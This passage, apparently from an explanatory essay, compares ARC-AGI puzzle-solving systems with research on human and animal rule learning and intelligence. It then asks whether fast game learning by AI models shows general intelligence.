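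Another approach is to choose rules that contradict what a player already believes. *Learn2Play Bench* does this with an office where stealing lunches leads to promotion. Success in such a game is good evidence that a model learned from its own attempts. But a reversed rule isn't wholly new, because a player who suspects a trick has one obvious alternative to try, the opposite. Such games also penalise knowledge that would normally be useful. A learner with no expectations about offices could look more intelligent than a well-informed one just because it had nothing to unlearn.

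### Solving ARC with one puzzle's worth of data

The surest way to know what a system learned beforehand is to let it learn almost nothing. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, took this approach furthest with CompressARC, a network of 76,000 weights. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle, which typically has about three worked examples. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

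CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. Suppose there are three examples, and each answer is a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible colours. Listing the colour of every square takes about 3.3 bits per square, or roughly 1,000 bits for the three answers. A rule such as "mirror the grid" might take 60 bits and produce all three answers exactly. A simpler rule might take 40 bits but get five squares wrong. Each correction needs about 11 bits to give the square and its colour, which brings the total to about 97 bits, so the mirror rule gives the shorter description. Applying it to the test grid also gives the missing answer. Choosing the shortest description amounts to using Bayes' rule with a prior that halves with every extra bit of description.

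The real system gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce an estimate of the total length, counting both the network and the corrections, rather than writing rules in words or trying them one by one. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These scores are low by the standards of 2026, but they show that a learner can sometimes find a rule from three examples with no earlier training. The system still has priors, because Liao and Gu built symmetries such as rotation, reflection and swapping colours into the network.

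### Small networks trained on many puzzles

Training on many puzzles together gives much better results. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps a draft answer and internal notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM trains more weights, and for longer, than its common description as a 7-million-weight network with no pretraining suggests. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, its training also adjusts more than 100 million other weights that store information about particular puzzles, which makes it partly a lookup table. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, gives the standard run as about 750,000 updates with 768 examples each, or 576 million presentations of examples, most of them repeats or altered copies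 of a small collection of puzzles. The time limit of the 2025 competition allowed only about a hundredth as many, so McGovern trained a network on public puzzles in advance and then adapted it to the new ones.

The transformer described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reaches nearly the same score without TRM's repeated revisions. It trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using about 1,000 puzzles. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, also learned to predict the question grids, but the later one predicts only the answers.

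The post reports that removing information about where each square lies in two dimensions lowered the system's score to 24%, as did removing the separate code for each puzzle. When the network trained on each puzzle alone, as CompressARC does, it matched CompressARC's score of 20%. More than half of the network's success therefore seems to depend on learning from other puzzles. People also benefit from seeing many puzzles, but they don't study the whole test before answering the first question, and the post concedes that this is a fair objection.

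The evidence points the other way for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, on which TRM builds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that learning from other puzzles helped only a little, and that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the particular puzzles in the test. The two networks differ in design, so both findings could be right. In either case, much of the learning happens on the test puzzles' own examples.

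Results from another set of small transformers support this. The best-documented one in *arc tiny transformer models* has 50 million weights and was trained on 3 billion tokens, about 12,000 times fewer than Qwen3. It solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles when it answered directly. It solved 47.75% after it trained further on the test puzzles' examples and used 128 altered versions of each question to choose an answer.

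### AlexNot

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot as a program that searches for other programs. It has no neural network. Like CompressARC, it favors programs that describe the examples most briefly. It keeps a varied population of candidate programs and gradually changes them, and a person can read every step of the result. Hand-written pattern-matchers suggest promising changes and encode core knowledge, such as ideas about movement, counting and sameness.

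AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 for each. Case and Danger compare this score with those of the top three entries of 2025, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%. But those entries were scored on private puzzles, while anyone designing a pattern-matcher can look at the public ones. A combination of AlexNot and the 2025 winner scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles.

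The table sets these systems beside Frieder's competition entry, which uses a large pretrained model.

| System | What it learns from | What its designers built in | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | Symmetries and a preference for short descriptions | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | Many puzzles, including the test puzzles' examples | Repeated revision of a draft answer; altered copies of puzzles | 45% | 8% |
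| Transformer from *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* | About 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles' examples | Positions in two dimensions; recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | One puzzle at a time | Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge | – | 13.33% |
| Frieder's entry | A large general corpus, then further training on records of agents at work | Tools for writing and testing programs | – | 87.22% |

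The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 13% and 87% is far too large for the choice of puzzles to explain. Pretraining on a large corpus seems to help a great deal on the harder puzzles, though the table doesn't show how much of that help comes from general knowledge and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

AlexNot's rank depends heavily on what is counted. It needs less data than any network that trains on many puzzles, and far less computation. But its pattern-matchers contain knowledge that its designers acquired over their own lifetimes, and Chollet's formula would rate it lower for whatever part of that knowledge helps with the puzzles. CompressARC has a lower score but fewer built-in concepts, so it could well rank higher by his measure, though nobody can calculate it.

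For ARC-AGI-3, where players have to produce their own evidence, Case and Danger offer only a design sketch.

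## Rule learning and general intelligence in people and other animals

Psychologists have used puzzles about hidden rules to estimate people's intelligence since the 1930s, long before Chollet designed the ARC puzzles. People who are good at these puzzles tend to do well on other mental tests too, which is the main reason for treating rule learning as a sign of general intelligence. But this tendency is much weaker evidence about one person than about a large group, and it may not hold between species.

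### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, as well as their ability to tell musical notes apart. He looked at the correlation between each pair of these six measures, which is 0 if two sets of scores have no relationship and 1 if they match perfectly. All 15 correlations were positive, even between subjects with little in common, such as mathematics and music (0.51). Spearman argued that a single general ability, which he called g, contributed to performance on all six.

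In its simplest form, his theory treats a person's score on test i as

score<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> g + s<sub>i</sub>

Here g is the person's standing on the general factor, and s<sub>i</sub> is everything specific to the test, including luck. The test's loading, λ<sub>i</sub>, is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, mathematics has a loading of 0.75 and music 0.65, so the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.48. The loadings of the six tests reproduce all 15 correlations between them to within 0.06.

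Larger collections of tests usually need additional factors, but a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people on a given test. In 1941 Raymond Cattell proposed dividing the general factor into fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired.

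### What might produce it

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that positive correlations between cognitive test scores don't prove that the brain contains a single general ability. The general factor calculated from them could be like temperature, a real property that causes the readings of several poor thermometers. Or it could be like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause their success.

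Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation of the second kind in Spearman's time. He supposed that the mind has many small independent processes and that each test draws on some of them. If there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses 50 at random, two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 without any general ability.

Van der Maas and colleagues propose instead that abilities help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. In their model, each ability x<sub>i</sub> grows at the rate

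dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>

K<sub>i</sub> is the level the ability would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. M<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability j helps ability i, and a<sub>i</sub> sets the speed of growth. Growth stops when

x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

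Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each M is 0.2. A person with a K of 10 for both ends up at 12.5 on both. A second person, with a K of 15 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning, ends up at 17.7 on vocabulary and 13.5 on reasoning. The second person reasons better only because of a larger vocabulary. In a population where the two Ks are unrelated and vary equally, the two abilities would have a correlation of about 0.38.

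Researchers can't always tell these explanations apart from correlations alone. When all the M values are equal, the growth model predicts the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Each explanation also has critics. Some argue that Thomson's theory fits poorly with brain injuries that damage one narrow ability. Others argue that the general factor appears too early in childhood for abilities to have produced it by helping one another. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that this second objection starts from a mistaken premise. They think all three explanations may be partly right.

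If Spearman was right, a rule-finding test could be a fairly direct measure of a cause that affects all other mental abilities. On the other two accounts, the test measures one part of a larger system, and it predicts the other parts only because of how human minds happen to develop or which processes the tests happen to share.

### Raven's matrices and number series

The best-known rule-finding test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John Raven published in 1938. Each puzzle is a set of patterns, usually in a grid, with one missing, and the person chooses the piece that completes it. For example, the number of lines might increase from left to right while the lines get thicker from top to bottom. In a number-series test, the person continues a sequence such as 3, 6, 12, 24. Both tests require people to infer a rule from a few examples, and psychologists use both to measure fluid intelligence.

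Raven's has a loading of about 0.80 on the general factor, among the highest of any test. The factor therefore accounts for about 64% of the variance in Raven's scores (0.80 squared). The other 36% comes from luck and abilities that matter for Raven's but not for most other tests.

Tests that don't require finding rules can also be good measures of general intelligence. In a sample of Scottish people who took a standard set of 11 tests, vocabulary had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.83. A vocabulary test mostly measures what people have already learned, such as the meaning of "reluctant". It can still be about as good a guide to general intelligence as an unfamiliar puzzle, presumably because people who learn easily have picked up more words.

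Raven's also depends on more than finding rules. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020), in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, describe an experiment in which 132 students repeated a sequence of seven simple decisions and had to remember which came next, while researchers interrupted them at random. Their error rates accounted for 20% of the differences in their Raven's scores. Keeping track of one's place in a series of steps may help with a puzzle that involves several rules, but the experiment shows only that the two abilities are correlated.

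Scores on two short tests can be quite weakly correlated. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, Raven's correlated at 0.23 with a synonyms test and 0.24 with a memory test, and a number-series test correlated at 0.25 and 0.26 with the same two tests. The general factor becomes useful for prediction mainly when psychologists combine many such tests, so that their separate errors partly cancel out.

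### What a correlation of 0.5 means for one person

Hambrick and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.5 between general intelligence and job performance, a size psychologists often describe as strong. The square of 0.5 is 0.25, so general intelligence accounts for about a quarter of the differences in job performance and leaves the rest unexplained.

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5, and scores on both follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as IQ scores do. For someone who scores 115 on the first test, the best prediction for the second is 107.5, but 95% of people with that first score would get between 82 and 133 on the second. If the first score were unknown, the range would be 71 to 129. When two people take both tests, the one who does better on the first also does better on the second about two times in three.

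An employer choosing among thousands of applicants could gain a lot from a test like this because the errors would average out, but a teacher using it to judge one child would often be wrong.

### Practice and rising scores

If Raven's measured only a stable general ability, people should score about the same when they retake it. In *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling*, 45 people in Guatemala took Raven's twice and solved about one more puzzle the second time (17.5 against 16.4), a small gain equivalent to about 2.5 IQ points.

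Practice can raise scores on broader sets of tests by much more. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) gave 203 people a mixture of tests in three sessions, and scores rose by about 10 IQ points from each session to the next. However, when Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) combined results from more than 150,000 people in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, they found no further improvement after the third test.

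Part of the gain comes from remembering particular questions. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review, people typically gain about 6 IQ points when they take an identical test again and a little over 3 when they take a different version. But if the new version changes only superficial features of the questions, the gain is often almost as large as with the identical test. People seem to learn how a particular kind of question works, which makes later ones more familiar. In Pallentin and colleagues' experiment, people's overall scores improved at similar rates whatever their starting score, so practice would barely change the ranking if everybody had the same amount. But it makes comparing someone who has practised with someone who hasn't a problem.

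Scores have also risen between generations, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* cites worldwide gains between 1909 and 2013 of about 35 IQ points on tests of fluid intelligence and 25 on tests of crystallised intelligence. The larger gains on fluid tests are surprising because these tests are supposed to depend less on what people have been taught. More recently, the rise has slowed in the United States and reversed in Denmark.

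Norway has an unusually good record of test scores because its armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954. The test includes figure matrices like Raven's, similarities between words, and mathematical problems. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mostly from the matrices and did not consistently reflect a rise in general ability. The later decline came mainly from the other two parts. Young men evidently got better at matrices in particular, perhaps because diagrams and abstract patterns had become more familiar.

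A study of American children supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed four decades of test scores from 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, aged 7 to 15. Scores rose more on non-verbal tests, and less on verbal tests, than the tests' loadings on the general factor would predict. But whether verbal or non-verbal scores rose faster overall depended on whether the researchers compared children born in different years or successive versions of the test.

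These findings show that a large gap in rule-finding scores between two groups can come from something other than general ability. Raven's can still be useful for comparing people of the same age and background.

### Finding the rules of a handball team

In Raven's, the test designer chooses the examples. Psychologists also study complex problem solving, in which a person manipulates an unfamiliar system to find out how it works and then tries to control it. This is much closer to learning a game than Raven's is. MicroDYN, a widely used test of complex problem solving, consists of a series of small simulated systems.

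*Taking a Closer Look* (Stadler, Fischer and Greiff, 2019) describes a task called "Handball training". The player coaches a team and can adjust three kinds of training, labelled only A, B and C. The screen shows the team's motivation, power of throw and exhaustion. The player sets the amount of each training, clicks "apply" and sees what changes, then draws arrows to show which training affects which outcome. The player can repeat this many times. In the version used in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, people have 180 seconds to explore each system, then receive target values to reach.

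Suppose a player increases A and C together and the power of throw goes up by four. Either training could have caused the whole increase, or each could have caused part of it. If the player increases only A and power goes up by two, A must have caused that change. With three inputs and three outcomes, there are nine possible arrows and so 512 possible diagrams. But three trials, each changing a different input, are enough to find the right diagram if the outcomes don't also change by themselves or affect one another.

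Stadler, Fischer and Greiff examined the recorded moves of 1,399 Finnish students aged about 16. Only 39% solved the task, and nearly all of them had tried each training by itself at least once.

| Strategy | Solved it | Did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Tried each training by itself | 523 | 143 |
| Did not | 21 | 712 |

The strategy accounts for most of the difference between success and failure. Schools teach it in science lessons, so some students may score low partly because nobody has taught them how to run a fair test. But 143 students used the strategy and still failed, although they spent about as long on the task and took about as many actions as those who succeeded. They apparently collected the evidence they needed but did not draw the right conclusions from it.

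### How closely this ability tracks intelligence

Some researchers have argued that complex problem solving is the same thing as intelligence, and others that it is entirely separate. Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the two, which means that one measure accounts for about 19% of the differences in the other.

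The correlation was higher for the newest kind of test, which uses several small systems, as MicroDYN does. Hambrick and colleagues put it at 0.72 after correction for unreliability. This correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests measured their targets without error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the share of the differences in its scores that isn't random error. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.7 and an observed correlation of 0.5, the correlation corrected for this error is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The corrected correlation is the better guide to how similar two abilities are, but the observed one is better for judging how well one test score predicts another, because actual scores include the error.

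Hambrick and colleagues also say that complex problem solving was more strongly linked to reasoning ability than to overall intelligence, but the meta-analysis itself found no significant difference between types of intelligence measure. Hambrick and colleagues suspect that the link with intelligence would be very strong if researchers compared a broad set of mental tests with a broad set of problem-solving tasks.

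It isn't clear how much MicroDYN adds to an ordinary reasoning test. *Complex problem solving*, a critique, reports that MicroDYN typically explains another 5% of the differences in school grades beyond what fluid intelligence explains. It also argues that grades are a poor standard for such a test, since teachers award them for many things besides solving problems.

A later study, *Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving* (Kretzschmar and Nebe, 2021), shows how much such results depend on the choice of tests. It examined whether working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, helps explain complex problem solving beyond what fluid reasoning explains. The researchers tried 16 combinations of measures with 152 people, and working memory added to the explanation in only two.

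### Video games as intelligence tests

Commercial video games give similar results, with an especially large gap between observed and corrected correlations. In 1986 Marshall Jones and colleagues compared scores on Atari games and mental tests, and found observed correlations ranging from 0.18 for a skiing game to 0.50 for a racing game.

María Ángeles Quiroga and her colleagues later had 188 university students play 12 games and take 11 intelligence tests. They estimated one latent factor for the games and another for the tests. Each factor represents what the games or tests had in common, without the errors and peculiarities of any single one. The two factors had a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that the games and the tests measured nearly the same thing, but many of the games were brain-training puzzles that resembled the tests.

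The correlation was lower when the games were more varied. In *Intelligence and video games*, Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues (2019) tested 134 people on ten games, including puzzles, the arcade game *Space Invaders* and the shooter *Splatoon*. Performance on the games had a latent correlation of 0.79 with general intelligence. Other researchers, who avoided brain-training games, found a correlation of 0.55, and it was strongest for puzzle games.

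Even with a latent correlation of 0.79, a single game may be a poor substitute for an intelligence test. If a game has a loading of 0.6 on the games factor and a test has a loading of 0.7 on the intelligence factor, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.79, or 0.33. The game would then account for about 11% of the variance in test scores.

These experiments also scored how well people played, not how quickly they found the rules, and *Space Invaders* is familiar to most people. None of the human tests above directly measures how few examples a person needs. Raven's shows everyone the same patterns and counts correct answers, and MicroDYN limits the time but not the number of trials.

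### Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow measured the speed of learning more directly in a 1949 experiment with monkeys. He showed a monkey two objects that differed in colour, shape and size, with food under one of them. The monkey chose one, and then Harlow presented the same pair several more times. The food stayed under the same object, whether it was on the left or the right. Then he started again with two new objects.

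The first choice in each problem is a guess, so its only use is to provide information (Medin, 1972). If the monkey finds food, it should keep choosing that object, and if not, it should switch. A player who follows this rule will be right half the time on the first trial and every time from the second trial on.

At first the monkeys improved only gradually within each problem. Over a series of 344 problems they became much faster, and by the end they were nearly always right on the second trial. Harlow said they had acquired a learning set. They had learned that one object in each pair was always correct and that its position didn't matter, so a single trial with a new pair showed them which object to choose. DeepMind's AdA also became a fast learner by practising on many related tasks.

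Harlow's monkeys look extremely sample-efficient on the last problem only if their practice on the hundreds before it doesn't count.

### The attempt to rank species

Learning sets seemed to offer a fair way to compare the intelligence of different animals, because researchers measured how much each species improved with practice rather than how well it did at the start. In 1965 the psychologist John Warren plotted the results for several species on one graph. Rhesus monkeys ranked highest, with squirrel monkeys and cats in the middle and rats near the bottom. This order matched what many people expected.

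But the experiments mostly used objects that the animals had to tell apart by sight, which suits monkeys far better than rats, so the ranking of species partly reflected how well they see. In 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats problems with smells instead, and the rats formed learning sets quickly. Louis Herman and his colleagues similarly found that a bottlenose dolphin did much better with sounds than it had with visual problems.

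The procedure can also matter. According to Medin, experimenters typically waited 10 to 20 seconds between trials. In that time, an animal that had learned the right strategy might forget which object had hidden the food. Some animals also care less about the food or have more trouble moving the objects.

Bailey, McDaniel and Thomas (2006) are more optimistic about comparing species. They cite Roger Thomas's proposal that researchers can adapt any test of learning to an animal's senses, movements and motivation, so that differences in these distort the results less. But two species then no longer take the same test, and a researcher can't be certain that the rat's version and the monkey's version are equally hard. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a species can't learn a rule, while success is much stronger evidence that it can.

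### What honeybees can learn

A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre and contains fewer than a million neurons. Giurfa, Zhang, Jenett and their colleagues (2001) reported in *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* that bees could still learn an abstract rule. They trained bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze with a blue or yellow disc at the entrance. One arm had a blue disc and the other a yellow one, and the bee found sugar water only if it chose the colour it had just seen.

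After 60 training trials, the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns that the bees had never seen. The bees flew to the pattern that matched the one at the entrance. A bee that had learned only "after blue, choose blue" would have had no basis for choosing between the patterns. Bees trained with the patterns also chose the matching colour, and bees could apply the rule across smells and colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample.

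*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews later experiments that extended the result to numbers. Bees learned to match displays of two or three items and could still do so when the colour, shape and arrangement changed, but they began to fail at four.

Some critics attribute the matching to flower constancy, a bee's tendency to keep visiting one kind of flower while it provides food. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on a reward from that flower, and the bees never got one from the sample at the entrance. Flower constancy also can't explain why bees could learn to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample. The reply is convincing, although the bees were experienced foragers and nobody knew what they had learned outside the maze. Their choices were random at the start of training, so they at least didn't arrive with a preference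 for matching.

The rule may not require much reasoning. Researchers have built a model of the known connections in a bee's brain that learns both "same" and "different" about as quickly as real bees do. In one simple mechanism, brain cells would respond less strongly to something the bee has just seen. A bee could then learn to fly towards whichever option produced the weaker response, even with new colours and patterns. Its behaviour would follow a general rule even if the bee had no idea of sameness that it could use for anything else.

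The bees' success also depended on the procedure. When researchers lengthened the path between the sample and the choice, they found that bees remember the sample for only about five seconds, so the same bees would have seemed unable to learn the rule in a longer maze.

### Why a marker can work for people and fail for bees

A bee's success on a matching test is no reason to expect it to do well at the other things that people with high Raven's scores tend to be good at, because those correlations come from comparing people with one another. People have similar brains, grow up learning many of the same things and take tests designed for them, so someone who is unusually good at one kind of problem is often good at others. None of this has to be true of other kinds of learners.

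Similarly, adults with longer feet tend to be taller, so a footprint is some guide to a person's height. A formula based on this pattern would give the wrong height for a duck, even if the duck's foot were measured accurately.

Researchers would have to test many species on many kinds of problem, each adapted to the animals' senses, to show that fast rule learning is a marker of general intelligence across species. The species that learned rules fastest would also have to do best on the other problems. Harlow's method used only one kind of problem, and the species ranked differently when experimenters replaced objects with smells.

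## Whether learning new games shows general intelligence in a machine

Since September 2026, the best AI models have learned unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people, or fewer. The argument that this makes them generally intelligent goes roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently.
2. A system can learn unseen games from little play only if it has this ability.
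3. So a system that learns unseen games as efficiently as people do has general intelligence.

The first premise is Chollet's definition. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* builds on it by defining AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The main difficulty is that this definition covers any human skill, and learning games is only one kind of skill acquisition.

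### Necessary, sufficient or informative

People who call fast game learning a marker of general intelligence could mean that it is necessary (every generally intelligent system has it), sufficient (every system that has it is generally intelligent), or only informative (a system that has it is more likely to be generally intelligent than one that doesn't). The argument above needs it to be sufficient.

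General intelligence can't require a human-level score on ARC-AGI-3, since most people wouldn't get one. Testers finished fewer than half of the public games they tried, and a blind person couldn't play them at all. Some ability to learn unfamiliar things is a much more plausible requirement, but it is also far easier to meet.

A score on the same test can become less informative over time. Suppose that 10% of the systems that take a test are generally intelligent, and that 90% of those pass, compared with 10% of the others. A system that passes then has a 50% chance of being generally intelligent. If developers start training for the test and the pass rate among the other systems rises to 60%, that chance falls to 14%.

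### Other definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a different definition in *Universal Intelligence*, published in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it by

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the sum includes every environment a computer could produce. Simpler environments get more weight, about 1 in 1,000 for one with a 10-bit program and about 1 in a million for one with a 20-bit program.

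On Legg and Hutter's definition, fast learning is a large part of intelligence but not all of it. A slow learner scores lower because it misses out on reward at the start, and some learning is unavoidable because no agent can know infinitely many environments in advance. But their formula doesn't penalise prior knowledge. If one agent works out a game in ten moves and another has the rules built in, the second scores at least as well, whereas Chollet's formula would favour the first.

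Their measure uses K, which nobody can calculate in general and whose value depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitably strange choice of language can make any computable agent look almost optimal.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took people as the standard in *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with a battery based on research into human intelligence. The battery covers ten areas, each worth 10%:

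- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Inferring rules from examples is only part of on-the-spot reasoning. A machine with full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and zero for everything else, might excel at ARC-AGI-3 but would score 30% on the battery. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

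Chollet would object that developers can give a system the knowledge and skills this kind of test measures by training it on enough data. That is a good reason not to rely on the battery alone, but it doesn't make knowledge irrelevant. A person who learned everything quickly and forgot it overnight would have great difficulty living an ordinary life. The first premise therefore reasonably defines one important ability, and whether to call that ability "general intelligence" is partly a choice of words.

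### Block's lookup table

The second premise is open to an objection from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagined a machine that passes an hour-long conversation test without thinking. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine looks up a conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would sound as intelligent as a person, but all the intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

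A machine that does well at a game that is already known is easy to build. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made. The program would fail at a new game because it learns nothing.

In practice, a machine could not play hidden games by relying on stored moves alone. A board of 4,096 cells in 16 colours can have about 10<sup>4,932</sup> starting positions, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could store a first move for each position. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made a similar calculation for conversations in 2014. He argued that a machine that relied on storage alone could pass only a test so short that it would hardly count as a conversation.

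Block had accepted that nobody could build his machine. He wanted to show that intelligent behaviour and intelligence are different things, and Shieber's calculation does not refute that. But a researcher judging a real system only needs to know whether its behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, and the practical reply is convincing for that purpose.

### Training on similar games

A system could learn unseen games quickly because it is prepared for games of that kind. This is a more realistic worry than a literal lookup table, which few people suspect the leading models of containing. EMPA learned 90 games at roughly human speed, and DeepMind's AdA adapted to new tasks in its 3D world within a few tries, but neither can do anything outside its own family of games. These agents are clear counterexamples to the second premise, unless the premise requires the unseen games to be much more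 varied than theirs were.

Developers could prepare a language model for ARC-AGI-3 in a similar way. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method that would work for the earlier ARC puzzles. A model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After enough rounds, few of the hidden puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model.

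To make such preparation harder, the foundation gave the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. As a practical test, it considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either. Suppose the shortest program for each game has 1,000 lines. The pair would fail the test only if a single 1,000-line program solved both, which would mean that one game's solution already solved the other. If the two programs shared 800 lines, a joint program would need 1,200 lines and the games would count as distinct. The designers' judgment of what felt new probably did more to keep the games distinct than this test did.

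The second premise is more plausible for GPT-6 Astra than for EMPA, because GPT-6 Astra was not built only to play grid games. But much of the evidence that it is general comes from its other abilities, so its game scores add less support than they seem to.

### Using computation instead of insight

A system can also do well by trying a huge number of possibilities. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by combining hand-coded operations and checking which combinations fitted the examples.

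ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to win by trying many actions within the game. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries explored as many actions as they could, hoping to stumble on a win. The winner, which used a network to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%, and the runner-up scored 6.71%. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they allowed exceptions for first levels. Random play wins the first level of LS20 about once in 355 attempts.

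*ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by counting only moves, a choice it calls "opinionated" because efficiency could also include time, computation and risk. A model can therefore write and discard thousands of programs between two moves without lowering its score.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is for. A system that finds the right rule by checking a million candidates has still learned it from little play and can use it as well as anyone, which satisfies the second premise. The search would matter more to someone who thinks intelligence means finding good ideas without searching through many bad ones, and counting moves can't show whether a system does that.

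### What a perfect score leaves out

Even if both premises were true of an ideal set of games, a real test covers only a sample. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter, which means it finished all 55 games in the hidden test set. If those games were a random sample from a larger collection, one could be 95% confident that the model would fail to finish at most about 5% of the collection. But that collection could include only games that the same studio might have made under the same design rules, so the calculation doesn't extend to learning a language, running a shop or looking after a child.

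ARC Prize said when it launched the games in March that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. In its later analysis of GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that the games have a "tightly bounded scope and format". Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. Real life often has neither feature. The foundation called the model's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it wasn't claiming that the model was AGI.

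Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, each test can only show that a gap exists, and a perfect score only shows that people need to look for gaps elsewhere. Introducing new tests is therefore consistent with his criterion, though it could look like moving the goalposts. The foundation is already planning its next test, which may cover open-ended invention and AI systems that improve themselves.

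A machine that learns new games quickly may still be unable to learn over longer periods. The median successful human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 8.1 minutes, whereas people spend months or years learning a trade. A model keeps information from a finished game only if its harness records it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking such workarounds for the ability they make up for. One of their examples is a model that relies on a very long input because it can't store new memories.

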